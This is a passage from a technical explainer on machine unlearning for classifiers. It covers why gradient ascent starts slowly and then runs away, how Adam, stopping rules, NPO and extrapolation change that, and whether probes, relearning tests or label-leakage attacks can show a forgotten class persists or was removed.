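| Gradient routing (children's stories) | Before training | Weights into the original neurons of five layers, for a few words | None | Added neurons and weights out of the original neurons |
| Selective gradient masking | Before training | None | All but the reserved parameters | Reserved parameters |
| MUDMAN | After training | Weights into MLP neurons, where the signs agree | All other weights | None in the main model |

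For gradient routing, the table leaves out the mixed gradients that reach the earlier layers.

Gradient routing and selective gradient masking both require a developer to know what the model should forget before training it. Neither method works when someone asks a company to delete their photographs from a face recogniser already in use, unless the company reserved parameters for that person in advance. Cloud and colleagues tried to adapt their three-step procedure to models that had already been trained, but did not succeed.

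## Why can reversal start slowly and then run away?

If a model already assigns high probability to the correct class on forget examples, reversing the gradient does almost nothing at first. When only the biases train, a reversed step on a forget example lowers the forgotten class's logit by η(1 − p_f), where η is the learning rate and p_f is the class's probability. The step therefore grows as p_f falls, from a thousandth of the learning rate at p_f = 0.999 to almost the full learning rate at p_f = 0.001, when there is hardly anything left to forget.

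### How long each part takes

Suppose a classifier has two classes and only its biases train, by full gradient ascent. The forgotten class's bias falls by η(1 − p_f) at each step and the other bias rises by the same amount. Let D be the forgotten bias minus the other, and measure time t as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For very small steps,

dD/dt = −2(1 − p_f) = −2/(1 + e^D)

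D + e^D therefore falls by exactly 2 per unit of time. At p_f = 0.999, D is about 6.91 and the sum is 1,005.9. At p_f = 0.5, D is 0 and the sum is 1, so the fall from 0.999 to 0.5 takes about 502 units. Falling from 0.5 to 0.001 takes about 4 more. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first fall takes about 50,000 steps and the second about 400.

About 451 of the 502 units of time pass before the probability falls to 0.99. The drop from 0.90 to 0.001 takes 9 units, so a developer who checks the model every 10 units could see 0.90 at one check and less than 0.001 at the next. After that, the loss −log p_f rises by about 2 per unit of time. The loss has no upper limit, and the forgotten bias has no value at which it settles on forget data.

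Selective reversal is slower than full ascent. It does nothing in the two-class case. With ten classes and the nine alternatives equally likely, the first of the same two stages takes about 1,130 units and the second about 9. For a single repeated example under full ascent, also training the head's weights speeds up both stages by a factor of ‖φ‖² + 1, so forgetting starts sooner and runs away faster.

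In a real forget set, the few pictures that the model classifies with low confidence cause most of the early movement. If 99 pictures have p_f = 0.999 and one has 0.5, the average push on the bias is six times what it would be without the last one.

Di, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*, give the slow start as a main reason why gradient ascent has a limited effect on image classifiers. Their remedy changes the target label. If K is the number of classes, it raises the true class's target from 1 to 1 + a(K − 1)/K and lowers every other target from 0 to −a/K. Ascent on this loss lowers the forgotten logit by

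η[1 − p_f + a(K − 1)/K]

With ten classes and a = 0.1, the push at p_f = 0.999 is 0.091 instead of 0.001. The added term never disappears, so it helps the reversal start but doesn't stop it. A developer could add the same term to the gradient of a single reversed bias.

### What Adam changes

The Adam optimiser also removes the slow start. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so a steady gradient of 0.001 produces the same step as a steady gradient of 1. In the two-class example with a learning rate of 0.01, each bias moves by at least about 0.01 per step, and p_f reaches 0.5 within 345 steps instead of 50,000.

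The gradient grows during the early reversed steps, and Adam's running average of squared gradients grows more slowly. With Adam's default settings, a single step can therefore be as large as about seven times the learning rate. After the classifier has forgotten the class, the biases keep moving by about 0.01 per step.

*How Hard Can It Be?* reports that one epoch with AdamW produced more forgetting and better retention than five epochs of plain gradient descent. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* found that Adam needed a much smaller learning rate than plain descent to make a vision transformer unlearn CIFAR-100 data, and that Adam's results depended more on the exact rate.

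Adam can completely cancel the effect of selective reversal. On forget data, selective reversal lowers every bias. If the developer calculates each gradient on the whole forget set, Adam lowers every bias by the same amount, the learning rate. This equal shift leaves the probabilities and gradients unchanged, so the next step has no effect either. Small random batches would break the exact cancellation, but it is safer to freeze the retained biases or train the biases with plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues' reversal stage may have had this problem if it used Adam.

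### How full ascent breaks a model

Most of the evidence on runaway ascent comes from language models. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. They measured forget quality as the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, and counted a value above 0.05 as success. When forgetting 1% of the data, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. With 5% or 10% to forget, the p-value never reached 0.05. The model's general abilities fell to zero and its answers became gibberish.

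In one of their smaller experiments, which is closer to a classification head, Zhang and colleagues trained only the last layer of a two-class model on top of fixed random features, with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. Within 1,200 steps of ascent, the model's predictions on the forget set came close to those of the retrained model. On the retain set, its predictions kept moving away from the retrained model's, even with an added retain loss.

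The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a case in which ascent raised a language model's perplexity to about 10^71. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss was about 163. Guessing at random from 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) left plain ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods because the retain loss exploded within tens of steps and the utility score fell to 0.000.

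But collapse does not always happen. Huang, Wang and colleagues (*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, 2026) ran plain ascent on TOFU for ten epochs and measured a utility of 0.633, against 0.635 for the original model.

Adding a retain loss helps only if the ascent is weak enough. *Loss is Not Behavior* derives the condition for linear regression when a method minimises the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss. With a single weight, let h be the curvature of the retain loss, including any weight penalty, and c the curvature of the forget loss. The combined loss has a minimum only if ρc < h. As s = ρc/h approaches 1, the distance between this minimum and the retrained model grows in proportion to s/(1 − s). The paper used a version of this rule with s = 0.3 to set the ascent strength for 330 MNIST forget sets, and training remained stable on all of them.

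This remedy does not work for the forgotten class's bias, because retain examples also push that bias down. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that ascent on cross-entropy can make weights and gradients diverge. It also found that weights grew excessively with a retain loss added.

### When one ascent step is enough

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single ascent step of the right size can work. The linear case shows why. Take a two-class model with weights w and no bias, and label its examples +1 or −1. Long training moves w towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, which has the form

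w = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i

where x_i is an example, y_i is its label and λ_i ≥ 0 is its influence. With the logistic loss, an ascent step of size β on example l subtracts β(1 − p_l)y_l x_l from w, where p_l is the probability of the correct label. Choosing

β = λ_l / (1 − p_l)

removes exactly that example's term. If the other examples are nearly perpendicular to it, the remaining weights are close to what retraining would produce.

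The formula also shows why repeating a step is dangerous. At p_l = 0.999, the right step size is 1,000 times λ_l. That step lowers p_l to about 0.5, because the rest of w has little effect on the prediction for this example. A second step of the same size would then subtract 500 times the example's original influence.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model is already close to a widest-margin solution.
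- Every input has a squared length between 0.9 and 1.1.
- Different inputs are almost perpendicular. In the linear case with 1,000 examples, the dot product of any two must be below 0.000025. For a two-layer network the limit is stricter still, and it shrinks as the number of neurons grows.

The result for two-layer networks is slightly weaker. The unlearned model is close to one that approximately satisfies the widest-margin conditions on the retained data, but several models can do so. The theorems also cover sets of examples, if each example gets its own step size.

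Pictures of one class usually have similar features, so class unlearning is very different from this setting. Melamed and colleagues also show that their unlearned network still classifies new data well when the examples come from two clusters. This is useful for deleting one person's record, but a developer who wants the model to forget a whole class needs it to classify new examples of that class poorly.

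When examples overlap strongly, even the first ascent step can make the model worse. In the one-weight example of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, the original and retrained models are identical, so any ascent step does this and no stopping rule can help.

### Stopping rules

The simplest way to limit ascent is to fix in advance how long it runs. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) runs ascent on CIFAR-100 for two epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, then trains on the retain set at rates of up to 0.1. To forget a CIFAR-10 class, *The Unseen Threat* uses three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001 and clips the gradient, scaling it down whenever its length exceeds 1. With the paper's momentum of 0.9, each step can move the parameters by at most about 0.0001, not counting weight decay.

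Selective reversal can also run for a fixed number of steps, but the right number depends on how confident the model is at the start. In the two-class example, the slow part lasts about ten times as long when the starting confidence is 0.9999 instead of 0.999. Clipping the gradient at 1 would have no effect on a reversed bias trained alone, because its gradient never exceeds 1.

Training can also stop when a measurement reaches a target. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that ascent has no obvious target value and that different examples unlearn at different speeds. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear pattern in the best stopping time. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tracks how many held-out forget examples still violate its forgetting condition. That number fell steadily under its own method but hardly changed under two others, one of which combines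 ascent with a retain loss. A stopping measure that works for one loss may therefore never reach its target with another.

For class unlearning, a natural choice is to stop reversing once the average p_f on the forget set falls to 1/K, the level of random guessing. A retrained model may give the class a lower probability than 1/K, but training on the retain set lowers p_f further.

Some methods build the limit into the loss. *BLADE* (2026) makes a language model less certain about its next token, and its loss gradient is exactly zero once the uncertainty reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum. *Forgetting to Witness* (2026) caps the forget loss, gradually lowers the learning rate and penalises the squared distance from the original parameters.

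Both the cap and the distance penalty would work on a single bias. Capping the loss at log 10 would stop the reversal on an example once p_f falls to 0.1. With a penalty of μ(b − b₀)², where b is the bias and b₀ is its original value, forget data alone can push the bias down by at most 1/(2μ).

### Making the push fade

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), multiplies the ascent gradient by a weight that shrinks as the model forgets. For a classifier, the forgotten bias would fall by ηW(1 − p_f), where

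W = 2p_f^β / (p_f^β + p₀^β)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the class, and β now controls how quickly the weight W shrinks. W starts at 1 and approaches zero as p_f does. For a logistic model with nearly perpendicular forget examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that under ascent the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows only logarithmically. NPO therefore doesn't converge either, but it takes exponentially more steps to move the same distance.

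Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push more abruptly. Most of their work concerns preference training, but they also tested a gate on a simple classifier. It multiplies the gradient by

g = 1 / [1 + (τ/p_f)^50]

where τ is a threshold, set to about 1/K in their 50-class test. With ten classes and τ = 0.1, the gate is almost fully open at p_f = 0.2, half open at 0.1 and 99.5% closed at 0.09. In the language-model version, the gate never closes completely. It lets through at least 0.7% of the push or at least 44%, depending on how it measures probability.

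The table applies these changes to the two-class example, with p₀ = 0.999. The times are in the same units as before.

| Change to full ascent on the biases | From 0.999 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 502 | 4 |
| Changed labels, a = 0.1 | 40 | 4 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 503 | 5 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 504 | 255 |
| Gate, τ = 0.1 | 502 | Never, in practice |

Neither NPO nor the gate changes the slow start. At β = 0.1, NPO also barely slows the runaway, because its weight W is still 0.67 when p_f reaches 0.001. *Loss is Not Behavior* reports the same dependence on β in experiments on forgetting MNIST classes. NPO with β = 0.1 behaved much like ordinary ascent with a retain loss. A related method with β = 2.5 had weights of about 0.0001 near the retrained model, so its forget loss had almost no effect. Swapping the β values made each method behave as the other had.

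Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested on TOFU, only NPO with a retain loss forgot 10% of the data while largely preserving the model's abilities. But when Huang and colleagues tested NPO on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles, its utility score fell from 55.2 to 0.0, the same as for plain ascent. The NPO they describe has no retain loss, and they evaluated it at the last epoch, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared methods at the epoch with the best forget quality.

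Over a long run, Adam can also undo part of the fading by gradually scaling the small gradients back up. A weight that fades within a short run still makes the updates smaller, because Adam's average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand steps.

In Zheng and colleagues' method, fading or gating only the bias could make the problem worse, because the head's weights would still raise the forgotten logit on forget examples and the bias would offset less of that increase. Fading and gating make sense for selective reversal only if the developer freezes the forgotten class's weights on forget data, or reverses and gates them together with the bias.

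### Extrapolating from a model that remembers more

Huang and colleagues avoid ascent altogether. They train a copy of the model on the forget set, with a penalty that keeps its predictions on the retain set close to the original ones, and subtract α times the resulting change from the original parameters:

θ_forget = θ_original + α(θ_original − θ_memorised)

This avoids the runaway, although a large α can still damage the model. On MUSE, a higher forget score means the model retains more of the articles it was meant to unlearn.

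| Model | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Extrapolation, α = 1 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| Extrapolation, α = 4 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| Extrapolation, α = 8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

Huang and colleagues use α = 4 by default, but α = 1 is much closer to the retrained model on forget-set knowledge. On the benchmark's privacy measure, α = 4 does better, scoring −19.8 compared with −58.8 for α = 1, but neither score is within 5 points of zero, the range that counts as safe.

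Extrapolation has a similar slow start, because a model that already fits the forget set changes little when trained on it further. In the two-class example, training the biases for another 100 units from p_f = 0.999 widens the gap between them by only 0.18. Extrapolation would then need α = 38 to bring p_f down to 0.5.

Extrapolating only the forgotten class's bias would avoid both the runaway and the conflict with the weights, but it would only subtract a constant from one bias of the original model, which BiasShift does without any training.

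## Is the class gone, and can others tell that it was removed?

If a method trains only the classification head, the features still contain the class. The feature extractor keeps its weights, so every picture keeps its feature vector φ(x), and a linear probe trained on those vectors recovers the class exactly as well as before unlearning. This applies to both Zheng and colleagues' two-stage bias reversal and BiasShift. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports a probe accuracy of 94%, the same as that of the model's own head.

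Anyone who kept the old head can undo such a change completely by putting it back. Anyone else can train a new one if they have labelled pictures of the class.

A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to train more than the classifier's head. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* compares training the whole network with training only the head for several unlearning methods. With one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, both versions of SCRUB brought forget accuracy to zero, but the head-only version had a retain accuracy of 93.12%, against 91.37% for the full version. Random labels and ascent plus descent showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

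### A weight vector that points the wrong way

Late in training, networks often approach a state called neural collapse. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their average, the averages spread out evenly, and each class's weight vector points towards the average of its class. Starting from this state, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* proves what happens when a head with a weight penalty descends on the retain loss and ascends on the forget loss while the features stay fixed. The forgotten class's weight vector ends up pointing directly away from its average feature vector μ_f:

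w_f = −cμ_f

where c is a positive number. In this idealised case, an attacker who knew the class could restore it by multiplying w_f by −1. The gradients for the different classes sum to zero, so the weight vectors do too. If μ_f has length 1 and there are K classes, each retained logit on a forgotten picture is therefore c/(K − 1), while the forgotten logit after the flip is c. With ten classes, it is nine times as large as any other. On retained pictures the flip lowers the forgotten logit, so it does no harm there.

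Real networks reach neural collapse only approximately, and the paper does not test this attack. Still, the result shows that the head's weights can reveal a forgotten class, because gradient ascent leaves the class's average features in them with a minus sign.

### Probing networks whose features did change

Methods that train the whole network could in principle do better. The next table gives the linear-probe accuracy that *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports on forgotten classes, averaged over at least five choices of what to forget. Every unlearned model in the table recognised at most 5.5% of the forgotten pictures with its own classification head.

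| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02% | 75.00% | 75.90% | 66.08% |
| Retrained | 77.35% | 85.20% | 60.94% | 30.36% |
| Ascent plus descent | 67.09% | 67.20% | 62.32% | 54.68% |
| SCRUB | 74.79% | 72.40% | 66.92% | 56.90% |
| Random labels | 92.49% | 79.00% | 72.08% | 57.82% |
| SalUn | 92.57% | 77.80% | 72.66% | 56.52% |

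Random labels and SalUn barely changed the CIFAR-10 features, although both could update them. With random labels, the model's forget accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed over the whole run. Updating the head reduces the loss fastest, and once that has happened, little gradient remains to update the features.

After SCRUB, the model never predicts the class, but a probe still finds it in three pictures out of four. The probe does slightly better on a model retrained without the class, so SCRUB passes this test when judged against retraining, while SalUn fails. In their own CIFAR-10 test, Yong and colleagues also found about the same probe accuracy for SCRUB and retraining, though both scores were lower than here.

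### What a model that never saw the class scores

The features a retrained model learned for other classes also fit the missing one, but how well they fit depends on which other classes are missing. In the ten-class CIFAR-100 test, the forgotten classes came from two groups of related classes, so retraining left out each class's closest relatives and never required the network to tell these classes apart. The retrained network's probe accuracy was 15 points below the original model's. On Tiny-ImageNet, with twenty classes removed, the difference was 36 points, and every unlearning method had far higher probe accuracy than the retrained model.

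With a single CIFAR-100 class, the retrained model scored ten points higher than the original. One possible reason is that a network clusters the features of its training pictures more tightly than those of new ones, so a probe trained on those clusters can draw the boundary too close and miss test pictures. The retrained network never trained on the missing class, so the probe is trained on features with a realistic spread.

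The choice of probe also affects the ranking. When *An Illusion of Unlearning?* assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average feature vector, the retrained model scored 47.06% on one CIFAR-10 class, ascent plus descent 52.00% and SCRUB 55.30%. The retrained model thus went from the highest of the three scores to the lowest.

In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) compare unlearning methods with retraining. They train several models without the forgotten data, using different random seeds, and measure the range of their probe scores at every layer. A method has left the class in place if it scores above this range, and has removed more than retraining would if it scores below.

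One study tested 14 methods on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and compared each with five models retrained without the class. Almost every method cut accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.6% or less, including one that only deleted that class's output. After the gradient methods, a new head trained on the network's features relearned the class better than one trained on the retrained models' features. After projection edits, which remove chosen directions from a layer, it relearned the class less well than from any of the retrained models. No approximate method stayed within the retrained models' range on every probe.

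Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no score based on outputs can establish that the class is gone from the network. Given any model that passes such a test, one can add the original network's features to its hidden layer and connect them to the output with zero weights. The outputs stay the same on every input, but a probe can recover everything the original network held. Yong and colleagues' theorem covered only outputs on the training data.

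Probes can also miss differences between forgotten and kept pictures. After one projection edit, a linear probe explained only 1.4% of the variation between the two groups at the edited layer, but 46% one layer later. Finding little difference therefore tells us only about the layer and kind of probe tested.

### Taking the class out of the features

Hatami and colleagues designed their method, DAMP, to remove a class at every depth. It divides the network into L stages and averages the features of each class at each stage. From the forgotten class's average it subtracts whatever a combination of the retained averages can reproduce. The remainder, scaled to length 1, is a direction q that belongs to the forgotten class alone. The method then replaces the weights W of the next layer with

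W(I − αqqᵀ)

so that this layer ignores a fraction α of any signal along q. The fraction depends on depth and on how visible the class is:

α = (2a − 1) · ℓ/L

where ℓ is the stage and a is the accuracy of a probe that tells forgotten from retained pictures there. At the third of five stages, with a probe accuracy of 0.9, α is 0.48. Early layers detect edges and textures that all classes share, so they get the weakest edits.

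The last edit, usually the strongest, changes the head's weights and leaves the final features φ(x) unchanged. Any removal of the class from those features has to come from the earlier, weaker edits.

To tell whether a method removes a class or only suppresses it in the head, Hatami and colleagues give each layer a score they call selectivity. It is the drop in a probe's ability to separate forgotten from retained pictures, minus the drop in its accuracy among the retained classes. Drops of 19 and 2 points, for example, give a selectivity of 17. A method that works only in the head scores zero, and one that damages everything can score below zero. Most existing methods they tested scored near zero or below, while DAMP came closer to the retrained network.

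On a ResNet-18 that forgot one CIFAR-10 class, DAMP's accuracy on the remaining classes was 86.20%, against 85.96% for retraining and 59.08% for gradient ascent with a retain loss. When a smaller network forgot 5% of the Tiny-ImageNet classes, DAMP's accuracy on the remaining classes was 34.68%, far below the 54.69% for retraining. When many classes are removed, the directions that look specific to them probably also carry information about the remaining classes.

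*An Illusion of Unlearning?* sets each class's weight vector in the head to that class's average features, recalculates the averages every epoch, and trains only the feature extractor. A forgotten class can then disappear from the outputs only if its features change.

| Method (one CIFAR-10 class) | Probe, ordinary head | Probe, fixed head | Forget accuracy, fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.49% | 85.71% | 80.70% |
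| Ascent plus descent | 67.09% | 68.02% | 54.50% |
| SCRUB | 74.79% | 60.68% | 33.78% |
| UNSIR | 85.29% | 31.16% | 12.91% |

The features of UNSIR and SCRUB now reveal much less, but none of the models stops predicting the class. According to the paper, its versions consistently score below the retrained model on the probe. In its reported results, this does not hold for random labels here, where the retrained model scores 77.35%, or for four of the five methods with twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes.

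The leftover predictions are a smaller problem than they look, because a developer who has weakened the class in the features can then lower its bias. BiasShift does this, and it stops the predictions with almost no downside. Lowering the bias works well as a last step, though it is a poor substitute for removing the class from the features.

### Relearning the class from noise

A probe needs labelled pictures of the forgotten class, so a critic can argue that the network learned something new from the probe. Dehghani and colleagues address this objection with a test that uses no pictures. It starts from the unlearned model and the name of the forgotten class, and has four steps.

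1. Draw random feature vectors and let the head classify them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the head assigns to it most confidently, with that label.
3. Keep the vectors that it assigns least confidently, and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Train the head on both sets, with the feature extractor frozen.

The random vectors only have to point the right way on average, even though they do not resemble real features. Ignoring a correction term, the first training step raises the forgotten class's logit on real pictures, relative to a retained class, if the average relabelled vector has a positive dot product with the average real one. Low-confidence vectors are a sensible guess because the unlearned model also tends to be unsure about real pictures of the forgotten class.

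The table shows test accuracy on the forgotten class for ResNet-18 models, averaged over ten choices of class.

| Model | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.5% | 56.8% | 1.4% | 64.9% |
| Ascent plus descent | 0.0% | 23.1% | 0.2% | 69.3% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 1.0% | 75.0% |

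The relearning lowered these models' retain accuracy by five to eight points on CIFAR-100 and by one to about three points on CIFAR-10.

The retrained model's result is the most surprising, because the model was never trained on the class and the test supplied no pictures of it. Training on the relabelled vectors in effect gives the head a category for anything that fits no retained class well, and the head often assigns pictures from an unknown class to that category. Some of the recovery in the other rows must have the same cause.

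For this reason Dehghani and colleagues subtract the retrained model's result. Their relearning score is

RS = 2R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

where R_f is the rise in forget accuracy and R_r is 1 minus the fall in retain accuracy, both as fractions. ΔRS is the score minus that of a model retrained without the same class. They report the largest ΔRS over the ten classes, which is a worst case. For ascent plus descent on CIFAR-10 it is +0.11, even though that method's average recovery is ten points below retraining. A positive maximum therefore shows only that at least one class was easier to bring back.

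Even so, gradient ascent alone left the class more recoverable on average than retraining did, on both datasets. Adding a retain loss fixed this on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. Two-stage bias reversal was not tested. It keeps the original model's features, so a new head trained on real pictures would certainly recover the class, but recovery from noise also depends on the head that the method leaves behind.

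### How others can find out which class is missing

The easiest way to tell that a class was removed is to show the model pictures of every class and see which one it never predicts. No unlearning method can prevent this, because the developer wanted the model never to predict that class. Leakage about the removal is a separate concern only when the attacker has no such pictures.

An attacker who can read the weights may simply look for an unusually low bias. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, describe two less obvious kinds of evidence, the first of which is in the head's weights. If someone keeps the model's feature extractor and trains new heads on small data samples, heads trained on retained classes resemble the model's own head more than heads trained on data the model has not learned do.

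The second kind of evidence comes from the model's responses. The attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until the model assigns it to a chosen class with as much confidence as possible. The resulting image usually still looks like noise to a person. The model becomes very confident for retained classes, but its confidence stays lower for a forgotten class. This works best with access to the weights, but an attacker can also do it by trial and error with only the output probabilities.

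In their label-leakage study, Zheng and colleagues tested these attacks on retraining, fine-tuning, random labels, gradient ascent and a method that subtracts recorded training updates. They measured success as the share of classes that an attack correctly marks as forgotten or retained, and compared this with a guessing rate of 50%. However, with ten classes, an attacker who marks every class as retained scores 90% when one class has been forgotten and 70% when three have.

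| Attack | One class forgotten | Three classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "nothing was forgotten" | 90% | 70% |
| Differences between head weights | 91.56% | 96.12% |
| Adjusted noise, with access to weights | 98.45% | 91.22% |
| Adjusted noise, outputs only | 77.75% | 75.89% |

Someone with access to the weights can clearly tell which class is missing. The evidence that an attacker can do this from outputs alone is much weaker, although an attack that scores below 90% can still be informative. For example, an attacker who narrows ten classes down to three, including the right one, scores 80%.

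The class's removal was as detectable in models retrained without it as in unlearned models. With one class missing, the attack that uses noise and the weights scored 99.75% on the retrained models. A head with an output for a class it never learned looks different from one that learned all its classes, so the trace doesn't come from careless unlearning. Evening out the biases might not stop the noise attack, which depends on how the whole model responds.

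### Whether the class was ever there

A different attacker already knows the class and wants to know whether the model once trained on it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, noticed that a model retrained without a class misclassifies it in predictable ways. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained without cars tends to classify them as trucks. Many unlearned models don't make this mistake in the same way.

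In the test, the attacker trains a simple classifier on a single number, the truck logit, to tell pictures of trucks from those of the other retained classes. The attacker then applies this classifier to pictures of cars, counts how many it classifies as trucks, and compares the count with that from one or more models trained without cars.

| Model | MNIST, 8 passes as 3 | CIFAR-10, car as truck | CIFAR-100, beaver as shrew |
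|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.61% | 90.10% | 74.87% |
| Fine-tuned on retain set | 58.67% | 76.65% | 56.76% |
| Random labels | 46.11% | 35.18% | 11.08% |
| Gradient ascent | 19.28% | 17.14% | 14.42% |
| SCRUB | 8.05% | 9.74% | 7.54% |

SCRUB did well on linear probes, but here it is the furthest of these methods from retraining. It trains the model to produce different outputs from the original model on the forget set, and there is no reason to expect a model trained without cars to differ from the original in that particular way.

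The low score for gradient ascent doesn't rule out the squeezing effect, which should push cars towards their closest lookalike, trucks. The test uses the raw truck logit, and a car's truck logit can be the highest of its ten logits but still well below a real truck's. Ascent on the whole network also changes the features, which the squeezing calculation holds fixed.

Selective reversal on the biases could leave an even clearer trace, since it spreads the lost probability evenly instead of favouring the lookalike. Training on the retain set afterwards might restore some of the preference for the lookalike. Zheng and colleagues report only accuracy and bias scores, so their results do not show which classes the model assigns to the forgotten pictures.

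Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose a remedy called TREW, which fine-tunes the model towards the answers that retraining would probably give. For each forgotten picture, it sets the target for the forgotten class to zero and gives each retained class y a target proportional to

p_y exp(βs_y)

where p_y is the original model's probability, s_y measures how similar the weight vectors of the two classes are, and β is 10 in their comparisons with other methods. Suppose a picture of a cat has probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog, 0.08 for horse and 0.02 for lorry, and the similarities to cat are 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Simply rescaling the last three gives 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. TREW's targets are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.005, which copies the retrained model's strong preference for the nearest class.

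Across CIFAR-10 classes, TREW scored 95.82% on the lookalike test, close to the retrained models' 95.27%, and its retain accuracy was half a percentage point lower than theirs. A stronger attack, trained on examples of both kinds of model, still distinguished TREW's models from retrained ones 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Hiding a removal and making one

An attacker can identify the missing class from a bias of −15, and an auditor can infer from the same value that the developer probably changed only the head. Two-stage bias reversal levels the biases, which makes the missing class harder to identify but can also make it harder to notice that the features still hold the class. A regulator who took the method's high bias scores as evidence of removal would approve a model from which a probe can still fully recover the class.

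Hiding which class was removed is still a legitimate aim, because revealing it can do harm no matter how well the data was removed. In a face recogniser, each class is a person, and the missing class is someone who asked to be deleted. Zheng and colleagues point out in their label-leakage study that an attacker who identifies the class can connect that person with the request, which defeats part of its purpose. A company may also not want competitors to learn which product or customer it has dropped.

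Even perfect removal can reveal which records were deleted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied simple models from which records can be deleted exactly, with the same result as retraining without them. An attacker who saw only the new model could do no better than chance at spotting the deleted records. An attacker who also had the old model ranked a deleted record above a kept one 95% of the time after a batch of 250 deletions, and almost always after a single deletion. Hiding deletions therefore needs its own protection, which a method can reasonably offer as long as nobody presents it as erasure.

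However, level biases help only against someone who can read the weights but looks only at the biases, and who has no pictures of the missing class and no earlier version of the model. A developer could often get the same benefit more simply by deleting the forgotten class's output, which leaves no bias to inspect. The remaining classes keep their logits, so the predictions are the same as with logit masking. Deleting the output fails if other software expects a fixed number of outputs, or if an old list of the classes is public. Like level biases, deletion doesn't change the features.

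More thorough removal can also be easier to detect. If an unlearned model's features hold less information about a class than a retrained model's would, anyone who can compare the two can tell that someone deliberately erased the class. The face-recognition service described by Cai and colleagues needs this more thorough removal because it releases its features, even though the erasure may be detectable.

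Developers can ease the conflict by giving auditors access that the public does not have. An auditor with the old model, a few retrained ones and pictures of the forgotten class can confidentially probe every layer, while outsiders see only a model with the output deleted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues go further and argue that proof of forgetting has to come from a record of how the model was computed. For two-stage bias reversal, such a record would settle the question by showing that the feature extractor never changed.
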